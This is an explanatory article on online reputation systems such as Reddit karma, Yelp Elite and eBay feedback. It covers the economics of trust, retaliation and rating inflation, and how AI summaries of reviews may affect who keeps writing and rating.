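# Online reputation systems such as Reddit karma and Yelp Elite status, and whether they survive when people read AI summaries instead of individual posts

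## What karma, Elite status and other online reputations are

An online reputation system is a set of rules that turns people's reactions to past behaviour into a public score, rank or badge. These reactions, called ratings, include votes on comments, star scores for restaurants and buyers' verdicts on sellers. The online marketplace eBay built one of the first such systems in the 1990s, because its buyers had to send money to strangers and wanted some sign of whether the goods would arrive. Discussion forums and review sites adopted the idea because they publish far more than anyone can read, written by people their readers don't know. Past ratings help those readers decide what to look at and whom to believe.

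Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, gives every user a score called karma. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, awards reputation points. Yelp, which publishes reviews of restaurants and other local businesses, names some reviewers to an Elite Squad. eBay shows a feedback score and a percentage for each seller. A post, comment, answer or review on any of these sites is a contribution, and its author is usually unpaid.

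### Reddit karma

Reddit has more than 100,000 active communities, or subreddits, each run by volunteer moderators. Users post, comment, and vote posts and comments up or down. These votes and a post's age determine how prominently Reddit shows it, as Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) explain in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, a paper with two co-authors from Reddit. The votes a user receives also count toward their karma, which appears on their profile.

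Karma only approximately matches a user's upvotes minus downvotes, according to the technology site Android Authority, which lists separate kinds of karma for posts, for comments, and for awards that users give and receive. Reddit does not publish the formula, so *Expressing Trust with Temporal Frequency of User Interaction in Online Communities* (2019), which compares reputation measures across several sites, does not describe Reddit's in detail.

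Much of karma's practical importance comes from how moderators use it. A community can require a minimum karma before someone may post or comment, according to *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Moderators can also set AutoModerator, Reddit's programmable filter, to remove or flag submissions based on the author's karma, so a newcomer's first post may be removed before anyone reads it. The French technology site Begeek, in *Reddit change les règles* (2026), compares karma to a bouncer who ended up turning away many genuine newcomers, and reports that Reddit now wants to rely on it less. Before Reddit sold shares to the public in 2024, it also planned to give users with more than 200,000 karma early access to the stock. By comparison, the columnist Dave Lee (2024) had collected 19,000 in 11 years.

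### Stack Overflow reputation

Stack Overflow publishes its rules for awarding reputation points, which Jiang (2024) describes in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*. An upvote earns the author 10 points, and an answer that the asker accepts earns 15 more. A downvote takes 2 points from the author and also takes points from the voter, which discourages careless downvoting. An accepted answer with three upvotes and one downvote therefore earns 30 + 15 − 2 = 43 points.

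The points unlock privileges. Users need 10 points to lift the restrictions on newcomers, 15 to upvote other people's answers, and about 50 to comment anywhere on the site. Of the 25 thresholds, 12 are at or below 200 points. The highest, at 25,000, gives access to the site's traffic statistics. A bar on each user's own profile shows how close they are to the next threshold. Most people never get near the top. Among 12,182 relatively new users whom Jiang sampled in 2023 and 2024, the median reputation was 51 points and the mean was 304, because a few prolific answerers pull the mean up.

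On Stack Overflow, a newcomer needs two upvotes or one accepted answer before they can upvote anything. Voters are therefore mostly people who have written something on the site, and a programmer who finds an answer through a search engine, copies the code and leaves usually does not affect anybody's score.

### Yelp's Elite Squad

Yelp selects people for Elite status rather than computing it from votes. The programme began in 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), reviewers nominate themselves or an "Elite Council" chooses them, and Yelp does not disclose who sits on the council or how many members the Elite squad has. Reviewers can also nominate friends. Business Insider reports that writing reviews and adding photos help a candidate, and that answering questions on business listings, publishing bookmarks and checking in at businesses can help too. Because the council works in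 secret, reviewers cannot calculate how many reviews or favourable votes would be enough.

Elite membership runs for a year at a time, and Yelp may revoke it from anyone who breaks its rules or harms the squad's reputation. Members get a badge beside their user name and invitations to parties, often with free food and drink. Yelp's examples of events range from cocktails on boats to "playdates with penguins", and at some events members meet the owners of highly rated businesses. The profile also shows how many years a reviewer has been Elite, and this record remains after the badge is gone. McGill University's *‘Elite’ Yelp reviewers hold outsized influence* (2024) reports that reviewers also keep some of their influence after losing the badge.

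Because Yelp chooses Elite members by hand, it can reward qualities that a vote count would miss, such as tone. A member of Yelp's community staff told Entrepreneur that the company encourages reviewers to be respectful and kind, and said that Elite members are.

### eBay feedback

On eBay the ratings concern a transaction, and nobody has to write anything beyond a short optional comment. The buyer marks the purchase positive, neutral or negative. Under the rules in eBay's *Feedback and seller ratings*, the seller can give the buyer only a positive mark in return. From the buyers' marks eBay derives two numbers:

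- feedback score = positive ratings − negative ratings
- positive percentage = 100 × positive ratings ÷ (positive ratings + negative ratings)

Neutral ratings change neither the score nor the percentage. A seller with 20 positive ratings and no negative ones has a score of 20 and a percentage of 100. A seller with 5,000 positive and 50 negative ratings has a score of 4,950 and a percentage of 99.0. The score mostly reflects how much the seller has sold, and the percentage reflects how rarely buyers complained, so a careful buyer looks at both. The names vary, even within eBay, whose help page *Seller ratings* uses "feedback score" to mean the percentage. Buyers also have 60 days from delivery to give one to five stars for communication, postage time, postage charges and the accuracy of the description.

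In August 2025 eBay said that about one in three buyers leaves feedback, and announced that it would start adding automatic ratings in the United States. If a tracked order arrives on time and the buyer neither complains nor leaves feedback, eBay adds a positive rating. It had introduced the same system in Britain that April. According to eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, the automatic rating in Britain appears seven days after delivery and counts towards both the seller's feedback score and the percentage of positive feedback. Australia followed in March 2026. According to eBay's *Get recognised for great service*, buyers there aren't notified of the automatic rating, but any feedback they leave later replaces it. Since most buyers leave no feedback, many of a seller's new ratings may now mean only that the order arrived on time and the buyer didn't complain, not that the buyer was satisfied.

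### The cycle the systems share

Reddit, Stack Overflow and Yelp all depend on the same sequence of events, which starts again each time a contributor comes back.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Someone posts a comment, an answer or a review | A contributor |
| Read | Other people come across it and read it | Human readers |
| Rate | Some of them vote on it | Human readers |
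| Rank and reward | The votes move it up or down the page and change the author's score or chance of a badge | Software, and at Yelp the council |
| Return | The author sees the response and decides whether to write again | The contributor |

The cycle needs a human audience for reading and rating. Only some readers vote, so a contribution has to reach many people to get a few votes. Ranking then affects reading, since more people see a post near the top of the page and can vote on it. Whether contributors come back depends less directly on the audience. People write again for many reasons, including recognition, and in Jiang's experiment a single extra upvote made users more likely to post another answer.

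eBay fits the pattern less neatly. The person who rates a seller has bought something from that seller, and the rating follows from the purchase and not from reading. Readers come in later, when the next buyer looks at the seller's record before paying. Even the ranking can work without them. eBay tells sellers in Singapore that a better track record, on a scale from Below Standard to Top Rated, brings a higher place in its Best Match search results. That level depends on defects such as undelivered or out-of-stock items, and eBay tells British sellers that feedback does not affect it.

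A site can also keep its vote and karma counts after losing its audience. Moltbook is a social network whose users are AI agents, with votes and karma much like Reddit's. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 6.7 million comments there and found that 97.3% had no upvotes. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had made only four posts, and the length of a contribution had almost no relation to its votes. The comparison with human forums is limited because these agents comment on a programmed schedule that has no explicit step for voting. Still, Moltbook shows that a site can have karma that gives almost no information about who writes well.

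### Two reputations in one review

Suppose that Ana, who has been in Yelp's Elite Squad for six years, gives a noodle restaurant four stars and writes that the broth is excellent but the service is slow on Fridays. Her rating goes into the restaurant's average, which is part of its reputation, along with everything else the public knows about it. Other people read her review, vote it helpful and notice her Elite badge. Her reputation as a reviewer is what they come to know about her.

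The restaurant's rating and Ana's standing can move in opposite directions, because a well-argued one-star review lowers the rating and may improve her standing. The rating comes from customers who have eaten there, whether or not they have read Ana's review, while her standing depends on people who read what she writes. Yelp keeps both kinds of record. Karma and Stack Overflow points measure the writer, but eBay's percentage measures the seller, and a buyer who leaves careful, accurate feedback gains almost nothing from it.

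### What an AI summary changes

An AI summary is a text that a language model writes from many contributions and that people can read instead of the originals. A summary of the noodle restaurant's reviews might read, "Diners praise the broth, though some mention slow service on Fridays." It includes Ana's observation but leaves out her name, her badge and the button for voting on her review. Someone who reads only the summary can still rate the restaurant after eating there, but can't vote for Ana's review. Many summaries link to their sources, and readers who follow the links can again see who wrote a review and vote on it.

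People see these summaries in several places. Google shows AI Overviews above its search results and offers a conversational version, AI Mode, that takes follow-up questions. Shopping and travel sites put a summary paragraph above their customer reviews. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use material from forums and review sites to answer questions about products, software or restaurants, often without the user visiting any of those sites. Reddit also has its own AI search, Reddit Answers, and in early November 2026 it launched Reddit Reviews, which combines opinions on a product from many communities into an overall rating, as Pringle (2026) reported in *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year*. A month earlier, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had told investors that AI Overviews and AI Mode were reducing the number of people Google sends to Reddit.

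If fewer people visit Reddit, votes may not fall in proportion, because only people with an account can vote, and a visitor who arrives from Google, reads one thread and leaves without logging in would not have voted anyway. The loss of votes may come later, since some of those visitors would eventually have signed up. Reddit seems to want visitors to sign up sooner. It has begun to restrict access for people who do not log in, according to *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026).

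If people read only AI summaries, the cycle still needs someone to write the material, and software can still count whatever ratings arrive. But it is unclear how many ratings will arrive, and whether contributors will keep writing for an audience that no longer sees their names.

Researchers have two main ways to find out what causes what on such sites. One is a field experiment, in which they randomly assign real users to get some change or not, so any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must come from the change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 97,616 people who were drafting posts in 33 Reddit communities. Some saw automatic guidance on the community's rules as they typed, and AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts from them than from the rest.

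Outside researchers can rarely switch a company's AI summaries on and off for randomly chosen users, so many studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a similar unexposed group. If posting fell by 30% on a forum whose questions chatbots answer well, and by 10% on a comparable forum whose questions they answer badly, the estimated effect of chatbots would be a drop of 20 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both forums would have followed the same trend without chatbots.

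## How a reputation lets strangers trade: the economics of online marketplaces

Someone who buys a refurbished phone from a stranger online runs two risks. The seller may leave a known fault out of the listing, or may take the money and then ship late, pack carelessly or send nothing. Economists call the first problem hidden quality (or adverse selection) and the second hidden action (or moral hazard). *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models such a phone seller, whose buyers can rely only on a claim such as "excellent condition" and the seller's reputation.

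George Akerlof explained in "The Market for Lemons" (1970) how hidden quality can shut down a market. Suppose half of the used phones on sale are good and worth $200 to a buyer, the other half are bad and worth $100, and buyers can't tell them apart. A buyer will then pay at most the average, $150. If the owners of good phones want at least $170, they stop selling. Buyers work out that only bad phones remain, and the price falls to $100. The good phones go unsold, although buyers would have paid more for them than the owners wanted.

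Hidden action does similar damage even when the goods are all alike, because online buyers usually pay before they receive the goods. A public record of past sales helps with both problems, because buyers can learn something about the seller from it and even a dishonest seller has something to lose by cheating.

### A sale between strangers

Tadelis (2016), in *Reputation and Feedback Systems in Online Platform Markets*, reviews research on how marketplaces create trust and uses a small example to show why a buyer who has to pay before the seller ships would take the risk. The buyer values a product at $25, and the price is $15. Shipping and handling cost the seller $5, and the product is worth nothing to the seller if it goes unsold.

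| What happens | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | $0 | $0 |
| Buyer pays, seller ships | $25 − $15 = $10 | $15 − $5 = $10 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the money | −$15 | $15 |

Some sellers are honest and always ship, while others are opportunistic and do whatever pays best. The buyer can't tell which kind a particular seller is, but believes that the seller is honest with probability p.

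If the sale happens only once and nobody else will hear of it, an opportunistic seller keeps the money, because $15 is more than $10. A buyer who foresees this expects to gain 10p − 15(1 − p), or 25p − 15, where p is the probability that the seller is honest. The expected gain is positive only if p is greater than 0.6. If only half of the sellers are honest, nobody buys, and the honest sellers lose their sales too.

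Now suppose that the seller can make two sales, a month apart, and that p is above 0.6. In the second month an opportunistic seller will cheat, since there is nothing left to protect. The first month is different. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. Cheating at once brings in $15 and ends the relationship. Shipping the first order brings in $10 now and keeps open the chance to take $15 next month, which is worth 15δ today. So shipping pays if

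10 + 15δ > 15, or δ > 1/3.

Almost any seller who plans to be around next month values the future more than that, so the buyer is right to trust such a seller. The prospect of a second sale is enough to make even an opportunistic seller ship the first order. Because both kinds of seller ship it, the buyer learns nothing about the seller's honesty when it arrives, and p stays where it was, which was already high enough. If the order hadn't arrived, the buyer would have known that the seller was opportunistic.

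A buyer who expects to come back can also start out less trusting. Suppose the buyer assumes that every opportunistic seller cheats at the first chance. If the first order arrives, the buyer then knows the seller is honest and can safely buy again. The expected gain becomes 25p − 15 + 10δp. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the first purchase loses $2.50 on average, but the possible second one adds $4.50, so the first is worth making. For very patient buyers, the threshold for p falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. A buyer who will never return has no such reason to experiment. A public record shares the result with other buyers, who would find it just as useful, without compensating the buyer who took the risk.

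### When some cheating goes unrecorded

The seller's side of the argument also holds if the second buyer is a different person, as long as that person finds out what happened to the first buyer. Tadelis's example assumes that the second buyer always knows, which is the weak point on a marketplace with millions of users. The following extension, which is not his, drops that assumption.

Let q, the observation probability, be the chance that an act of cheating gets onto the record and the next buyer sees it there. Buyers who see a complaint refuse to deal, and buyers who see none go on trusting. A seller who ships the first order still expects 10 + 15δ. One who cheats now gets $15 at once and, with probability 1 − q, gets away with it and can cheat again, which makes 15 + 15δ(1 − q). Honesty in the first sale pays if

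10 + 15δ > 15 + 15δ(1 − q), or δq > 1/3.

When δ is 0.9, q must be above 0.37, which means buyers must report, and later buyers must see, more than 37% of all cheating. Below that level, an opportunistic seller does better by cheating from the start, however patient the buyers are.

This result assumes that the seller makes exactly two sales and can't predict which buyers will complain. It also assumes that honest sellers never receive a complaint, that a single complaint ends the seller's business, and that nobody can start again under a new name. The assumption that buyers trust a clean record is more plausible. In this setting a clean record never makes it less likely that the seller is honest, so a buyer who was willing to trust at the outset has no reason to stop.

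The number of future sales matters a great deal. Suppose the seller instead expects to make one sale a month indefinitely. Honest trading then brings in $10 a month, which is worth $10/(1 − δ) today, and one recorded complaint would end this income from the next month on. Honesty is more profitable if q is above (1 − δ)/(2δ).

| Discount factor δ | Lowest q that keeps the seller honest in the first of two sales | Lowest q with sales every month, indefinitely |
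|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 35% | 3% |

An established business therefore needs surprisingly little watching, while a seller who is about to quit needs a lot, and no amount of watching deters cheating in the very last sale. eBay's statement that about one in three buyers leaves feedback gives a rough idea of where a real marketplace stands. If cheated buyers reported as often as everyone else, q would be at most about 33%. That is slightly too low for the seller with two sales and far more than enough for the one who means to stay. (Cheated buyers may of course complain more often than contented ones stop to praise, or less often if they fear a quarrel.)

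eBay once changed its rules in a way that probably raised q. Until May 2008 a seller who received a negative rating could give the buyer one in return, so complaining had a cost. eBay then took this power away. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009. To measure satisfaction they used the anonymous star ratings, which buyers could give without fear of retaliation for a year before the change as well as after it. Satisfaction rose, and sellers left the market no faster than before. It seems that existing sellers took more trouble, as the hidden-action account predicts, and that the improvement did not come from bad sellers leaving. The new rule applied to everyone at once, so other changes at eBay in the same months could explain part of the rise.

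### What a good record is worth on eBay

Sellers with better records should get higher prices if buyers pay attention to those records. This is hard to test by comparing sellers, because experienced sellers also write better listings, answer emails faster and may have better goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) counted at least 15 earlier studies, nearly all of which compared sellers this way, and the results did not agree. In one study of collectible coins, a third negative rating cut the price by 11%, or about $19 on an average coin. That study and two others found that positive ratings made no difference.

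So they ran the first randomised experiment on an online reputation system in a real market. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay under a name with a score above 2,000 and one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and sorted postcards into pairs of lots, matched by subject and value. He used a random device to choose which lot of each pair to sell under his established name, and sold the other under a new one. The two listings gave the same information but had different layouts and appeared in different weeks. All buyers got the same service. The team discarded two pairs because of a pricing error, which left 198.

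Swanson's established account sold 63% of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56%. Taking the unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to nearly 19% more. It is statistically significant by the usual standard only because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance.

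Some or even all of the premium may have come from bidders' private experience with Swanson rather than from his score, as Resnick and colleagues concede. Of the 137 people who bid on lots listed under his established name, 23 had left him feedback before the experiment began, compared with 13 of the 121 who bid on the new accounts' lots.

In their second test, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left them one or two negative ratings, saying that the cards were in worse condition than listed or did not match the listing. Swanson then offered 35 more matched pairs of lots, one from an account with negative ratings and one from an account without. Surprisingly, the accounts with negative ratings sold almost as many lots as the clean ones, 14 compared with 16. In the pairs where bids showed a preference, buyers favoured the clean account 9 times and the account with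 negative ratings 11 times.

With only 35 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty. The researchers guessed that most buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the net score, and a buyer had to click on it to find the negatives. An account with 14 positive ratings and two negative ones showed the same score of 12 as an account with 12 positives and no negatives. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings beside the score, and an early version of a study by the economists Luis Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that the share of negatives affected prices only from then on. In the extended trust game, a complaint that buyers don't see adds nothing to q.

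*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) follows individual eBay sellers over time. eBay did not publish how much each seller sold, so the two economists used the rate of feedback as a stand-in for the rate of sales. A typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, someone who sold 100 items a week would sell about 122 a week after four weeks of growth, or about 72 a week after four weeks of decline.

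This penalty is much harsher than any in the postcard experiment, but the figures are observational. A seller who falls ill or takes on too many orders may disappoint a buyer and lose sales in the same week without one causing the other. Later negatives arrived 25% faster than the first and did far less harm. Sellers may try less hard after losing a spotless record because they have less to protect, or their service may already have been getting worse. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negatives than usual just before they left. The second finding matches the trust game's prediction for the last month, when a good reputation is no longer useful.

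### What a star is worth to a restaurant

Researchers face the same problem with Yelp ratings, since good restaurants get better ratings and would attract more customers even without them. Michael Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) gets around it by using the way Yelp rounded ratings. Yelp prominently displayed each restaurant's average to the nearest half star, so a restaurant with an average of 3.24 showed three stars and one with 3.26 showed three and a half. Diners liked the two almost equally, so if the second earns noticeably more, the displayed stars are the likely reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

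Luca combined Yelp's ratings with revenue figures from Washington State's tax authority. The data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). One more star raised revenue by 5% to 9%, but only for independent restaurants. Diners already know what to expect from a chain, so they learn little from its rating. Luca concludes that online reviews take the place of older forms of reputation, such as a familiar brand.

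Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, used the same rounding to study reservations. An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points (49%) more often, which implies a rise from about 39% of the time to about 58%. The effect was larger where diners had few other sources of information. The comparisons in both studies are valid only if restaurants just above a threshold resemble those just below it. They would not be valid if owners just short of the next half star wrote themselves positive reviews, and Anderson and Magruder point out that rewards of this size give owners a motive to fake reviews.

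Luca also found that diners reacted more strongly to a restaurant's rating when it rested on many reviews and when Yelp had certified the reviewers as Elite. The number of friends a reviewer had on Yelp did not matter. The reputations of restaurants and reviewers are therefore connected. A rating counts for more when customers have some reason to trust the people behind it, and someone who reads a summary without names or badges lacks that reason.

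### Why a long record can stop working

The trust game with q assumed that honest sellers never get a complaint. In practice, parcels go missing and some customers are impossible to please. If one bad rating ruined a seller, honest sellers would soon go out of business too. Buyers therefore have to forgive an occasional bad rating, so an opportunistic seller can get away with cheating occasionally.

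Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, worked out where this leads in the long run. A long-lived seller faces a sequence of buyers who each buy once. The buyers never observe the seller's effort. After each sale everyone sees a public signal, such as a good or bad rating, which is more likely to be good if the seller made an effort but can turn out either way. The paper illustrates this with a small game. If its two players are a seller and a buyer, the payoffs look like this, with the seller's first:

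| | Buyer pays for the premium version | Buyer pays for the basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes an effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Seller cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single sale, the seller gains by cutting corners whatever the buyer does. The buyer expects this and pays for the basic version, and each gets a payoff of 1. A seller who could make a binding public promise of effort would get 2. Repeated sales help, but noisy ratings limit how much. If ratings are good 90% of the time after effort and 50% of the time without it, even a very patient seller can average at most 1.75 per sale, because buyers must react to bad ratings to keep the seller honest, and some bad ratings follow real effort.

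Reputation matters when buyers think there is some chance, however small, that the seller is a committed type who makes an effort every time. An ordinary seller can then profit by imitating that type. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had already shown that a patient enough seller can earn an average close to the full 2 this way, measured from the start of trading. Cripps and colleagues proved that the effect is temporary. Buyers eventually become certain that an ordinary seller is ordinary, and trade reverts to what it would have been if nobody had ever believed in the committed type.

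The rough argument is that if an ordinary seller made an effort every time, they would behave exactly like a committed seller, and ratings could not help buyers tell the two apart. A bad rating would then not change anyone's opinion of the seller, so the seller would have no reason to make the effort. An ordinary seller must therefore cut corners at least some of the time. This leads to bad ratings slightly more often than a committed seller would get, and with enough ratings buyers notice the difference.

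A single lapse does less damage to a seller's rating as the record gets longer. An eBay seller with 20 positive ratings who receives a first negative drops from 100% to 95.2%. For a seller with 5,000 positives and 50 negatives, one more negative moves the percentage from 99.01 to 98.99, a change no buyer will care about. The established seller can therefore get away with being careless repeatedly, but eventually the lapses lower the rating enough for buyers to notice.

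The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and a reputation may be useful for years before it fades. The proof also assumes that buyers observe the seller's behaviour imperfectly. If they could recognise every lapse, the first one would reveal what kind of seller they were dealing with, and fear of that exposure could sustain a reputation indefinitely. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last in real markets only if buyers keep having new reasons to doubt who the seller is. Restaurants, for example, change owners and chefs, so last year's reviews are an incomplete guide to their current quality and recent reviews still matter.

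### How a coarse rating can do better

A marketplace can create a similar effect by controlling what buyers see. In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011), buyers cannot see past signals. A central body such as eBay observes them all and announces one of a limited number of ratings in each period. Ekmekci proves that such a system can be designed so that, after any history, the seller can still expect almost as much as from a binding promise of good behaviour. In the game above, that would be close to 2 per sale indefinitely, whereas with a full public record the seller's reputation would eventually disappear.

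A marketplace could do this with less information by showing buyers only whether a seller is currently "top rated". Buyers then can't look up years of small lapses and conclude that the seller is ordinary. They know only that the seller belongs to a group that includes some committed sellers. A few bad ratings at the wrong time can remove the label as easily after 5,000 sales as after 50, so the seller always has a reason to avoid lapses.

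Ekmekci shows that a suitable rating system exists, but not every short label will work. The gain also disappears if buyers are sure that no committed sellers exist, because hiding information then can't improve on full disclosure. Ekmekci also constructs other limited ratings that leave almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so a system that is good for sellers may not be the best one for buyers.

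A coarse rating helps buyers only if it separates the things they need to tell apart. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) considers buyers who see only how often a seller's recent actions fell into each of a few broad categories. If one category covers every action, they learn nothing. Buyers also learn almost nothing when nearly every seller has the highest rating. This happens in the model in *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), where sellers can inflate their ratings, when the reward for a top rating becomes very large. If 70% of sellers are good and every seller shows five stars, then five stars mean a 70% chance of a good seller, which buyers could have guessed without any rating. Sensible buyers will discount the stars, but they can't tell which sellers deserved them.

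A marketplace's sales figures might not show the harm done when its ratings become less informative. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) fits a model to an illegal online market, where cheated customers have little recourse to the police, and simulates the effect of less informative ratings. In the simulation, bad sellers survive longer at first because they can hide their quality better, and good sellers earn less. Total sales can still rise because fewer bad sellers leave.

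### What follows for AI summaries

An AI summary of reviews is also a coarse announcement based on a longer record, so these models suggest that replacing a thousand reviews with a sentence or two need not harm a business's reputation. A restaurant still has reason to cook well if a run of bad evenings would soon make its summary less flattering. That reason might even be stronger than with an average of 5,000 old ratings, which new ratings barely change. But the summary has to change when the reviews do, and it has to distinguish good restaurants from mediocre ones. If the software writes something favorable about every restaurant, its summaries are no more useful for choosing between them than a rating with only one category.

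Condensing feedback may also make people more willing to report bad experiences. Luca (2016), in *Designing Online Marketplaces*, proposes that marketplaces worried about retaliation could show only combined feedback, so that sellers can't identify the buyer who complained. Users would get less information, but it might be more honest.

Letting sellers tamper with the record is more dangerous than shortening it. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) finds that even a small share of opportunistic sellers who can manipulate their own records may considerably reduce the benefits of trade for everyone. Ekmekci's result relies on the central body seeing every signal before it decides what to announce. If sellers can remove bad reviews first, the central body can't take them into account, and q falls just as if buyers had never posted them.

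All of these models also assume that reports arrive automatically. In Cripps and colleagues' model and in Ekmekci's, a new signal appears after every sale without any effort from anyone. Neither model includes a reviewer who has to find the time to write or who might give up because nobody reads the result. Resnick and colleagues point out that a purely selfish buyer would never leave feedback, since it takes effort and benefits only strangers. When two of them examined eBay's early records, they found that about half of the buyers had left feedback anyway, which they attributed largely to courtesy.

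## Who leaves ratings, and what the ratings measure

A buyer who leaves feedback does unpaid work for strangers. Economists call feedback a public good because anyone can use it, whether or not they contributed, and one person reading a review doesn't stop others from reading it. Because raters get so little of the benefit themselves, economists would expect people to leave too few ratings.

*The Market for Evaluations* (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) showed that, besides a shortage of evaluations, the wrong people may go first and people may waste time waiting for one another.

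### Who should try it first

In their model, trying a product takes time or money, but sharing a verdict takes neither, and everyone is honest. Even a free product takes time to try. Their extreme case is the electronic bulletin board, where messages are free to read but nobody can read them all.

Suppose Ben and Clara are each wondering whether to read a long new novel. The novel is equally likely to be good or bad, and they have the same taste, so if one of them reads it, the other learns for certain whether it is worth reading. The table uses the payoffs from the paper's three examples.

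| Ben's payoff if good / bad | Clara's payoff if good / bad | What they do if left alone | What would be best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 / −12 | +10 / −12 | Nobody reads it (total 0) | One reads, the other waits (−1 + 5 = 4) |
| +10 / −12 | +40 / −20 | Clara reads first (5 + 10 = 15) | Ben reads first (−1 + 20 = 19) |
| +12 / −10 | +12 / −10 | Each holds out for the other (total 2) | One reads at once (1 + 6 = 7) |

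If two readers would each gain 10 from a good novel and lose 12 from a bad one, and the odds are even, reading first is worth half of 10 minus half of 12, or −1. Waiting for the other's verdict is worth 5, because the one who waits reads the novel only if it is good. So both wait, and neither learns whether the novel is good.

If Clara cares much more about the novel than Ben does, she expects to gain 10 by reading it straight away, so she goes first and Ben benefits. But she also has more to lose from a bad book, and she would gain 20 if Ben read it first and could warn her. Their combined gain would be larger if Ben went first, but he refuses because he would lose 1.

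When two readers each stand to gain 12 or lose 10 from a novel, either would read it at once if they were alone. Together, they both put it off, because each hopes the other will read it first and they can learn from the result. If they lose something by waiting, each can expect to gain only 1, the same as if they had nobody to learn from.

Avery and colleagues propose a broker who pays people to read first. If Ben and Clara both face a loss of 1 from reading first, a payment of 6 leaves the first reader with 5, which is what the one who waits gets. If Clara has more at stake, the broker can offer 7 to whoever reads first. Ben accepts because he gets 6 by reading first and 5 by waiting. Clara declines because she gets 17 by reading first and 20 by waiting. The broker has to know what preferences exist in the group, but not who has which.

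Funding the payments is harder. Avery and colleagues prove that a broker whose scheme gets the right people to go first can achieve any two of the following goals, but not always all three: paying everyone the same for the same task, covering its costs from participants' fees, and leaving every participant better off for joining.

The model also predicts that mistaken ratings will mostly be too low. When a good product gets bad early reviews, people stop trying it, so nobody corrects those reviews, whereas good early reviews of a bad product lead more people to try it and find out that it's bad.

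### People rate anyway

Most sites never adopted such payments, but people still leave ratings. Tadelis puts the share of eBay buyers who left feedback at about 65% in 2016 and more than 80% in the site's early days. The early figure may be too high. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found about 70% in 2006 and 2007, and lists earlier studies with results between 41% and 68%, depending on the goods and the year. eBay's own figure for 2025 is much lower, at one in three.

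People left some of this feedback out of courtesy and some as an exchange of favours. Until 2008 eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other freely, and many sellers promised a positive rating to any buyer who left one. Bolton and colleagues examined 700,000 transactions from seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left it in about 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. Sellers left feedback 87% of the time if the buyer had already done so, and 51% of the time otherwise. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, they left feedback on roughly 36% to 41% of sales.

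This exchange helped to get satisfactory sales onto the record. It also gave sellers a way to punish complaints.

### Retaliation on eBay

Bolton and colleagues measured how closely buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other agreed, on a scale where 1 means that they always match and 0 means that they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. The order shouldn't have mattered if sellers had judged buyers on their merits.

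The timing also suggests revenge. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers typically responded to a negative rating with their own within a day, but took three days to give a negative rating to a buyer who had praised them. The paper's counts imply that when a buyer complained first and the seller then left a rating, the seller's rating was bad at least four times out of five.

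Many buyers seem to have kept quiet as a result. Two-thirds of the eBay users in one of the paper's samples had a perfect record. Yet Dellarocas and Wood (2008) estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied after about 21% of sales, using the pattern of missing feedback to infer what silent buyers thought.

An obvious remedy is to keep both ratings secret until both sides have submitted them or the deadline has passed. eBay's Brazilian site, MercadoLivre, worked roughly this way, and its buyers gave a neutral, negative or withdrawn rating 18.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the United States. Some of that gap may come from Brazil's postal and payment services. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, allows a cleaner comparison because it switched to secret ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, so clients and programmers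 had stopped copying each other. But the average rating hardly changed, and programmers received fewer ratings.

eBay instead took away sellers' power to give negative ratings, the 2008 change that Klein and colleagues studied.

### Why scores drift upwards

Ratings can lose their meaning even when people can't retaliate against a bad rating by giving one back. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and design. Neither side sees the other's rating before submitting its own. Over six years, the share of freelancers receiving five stars rose from 33% to 85%. Average scores also rose in the four other marketplaces with available data.

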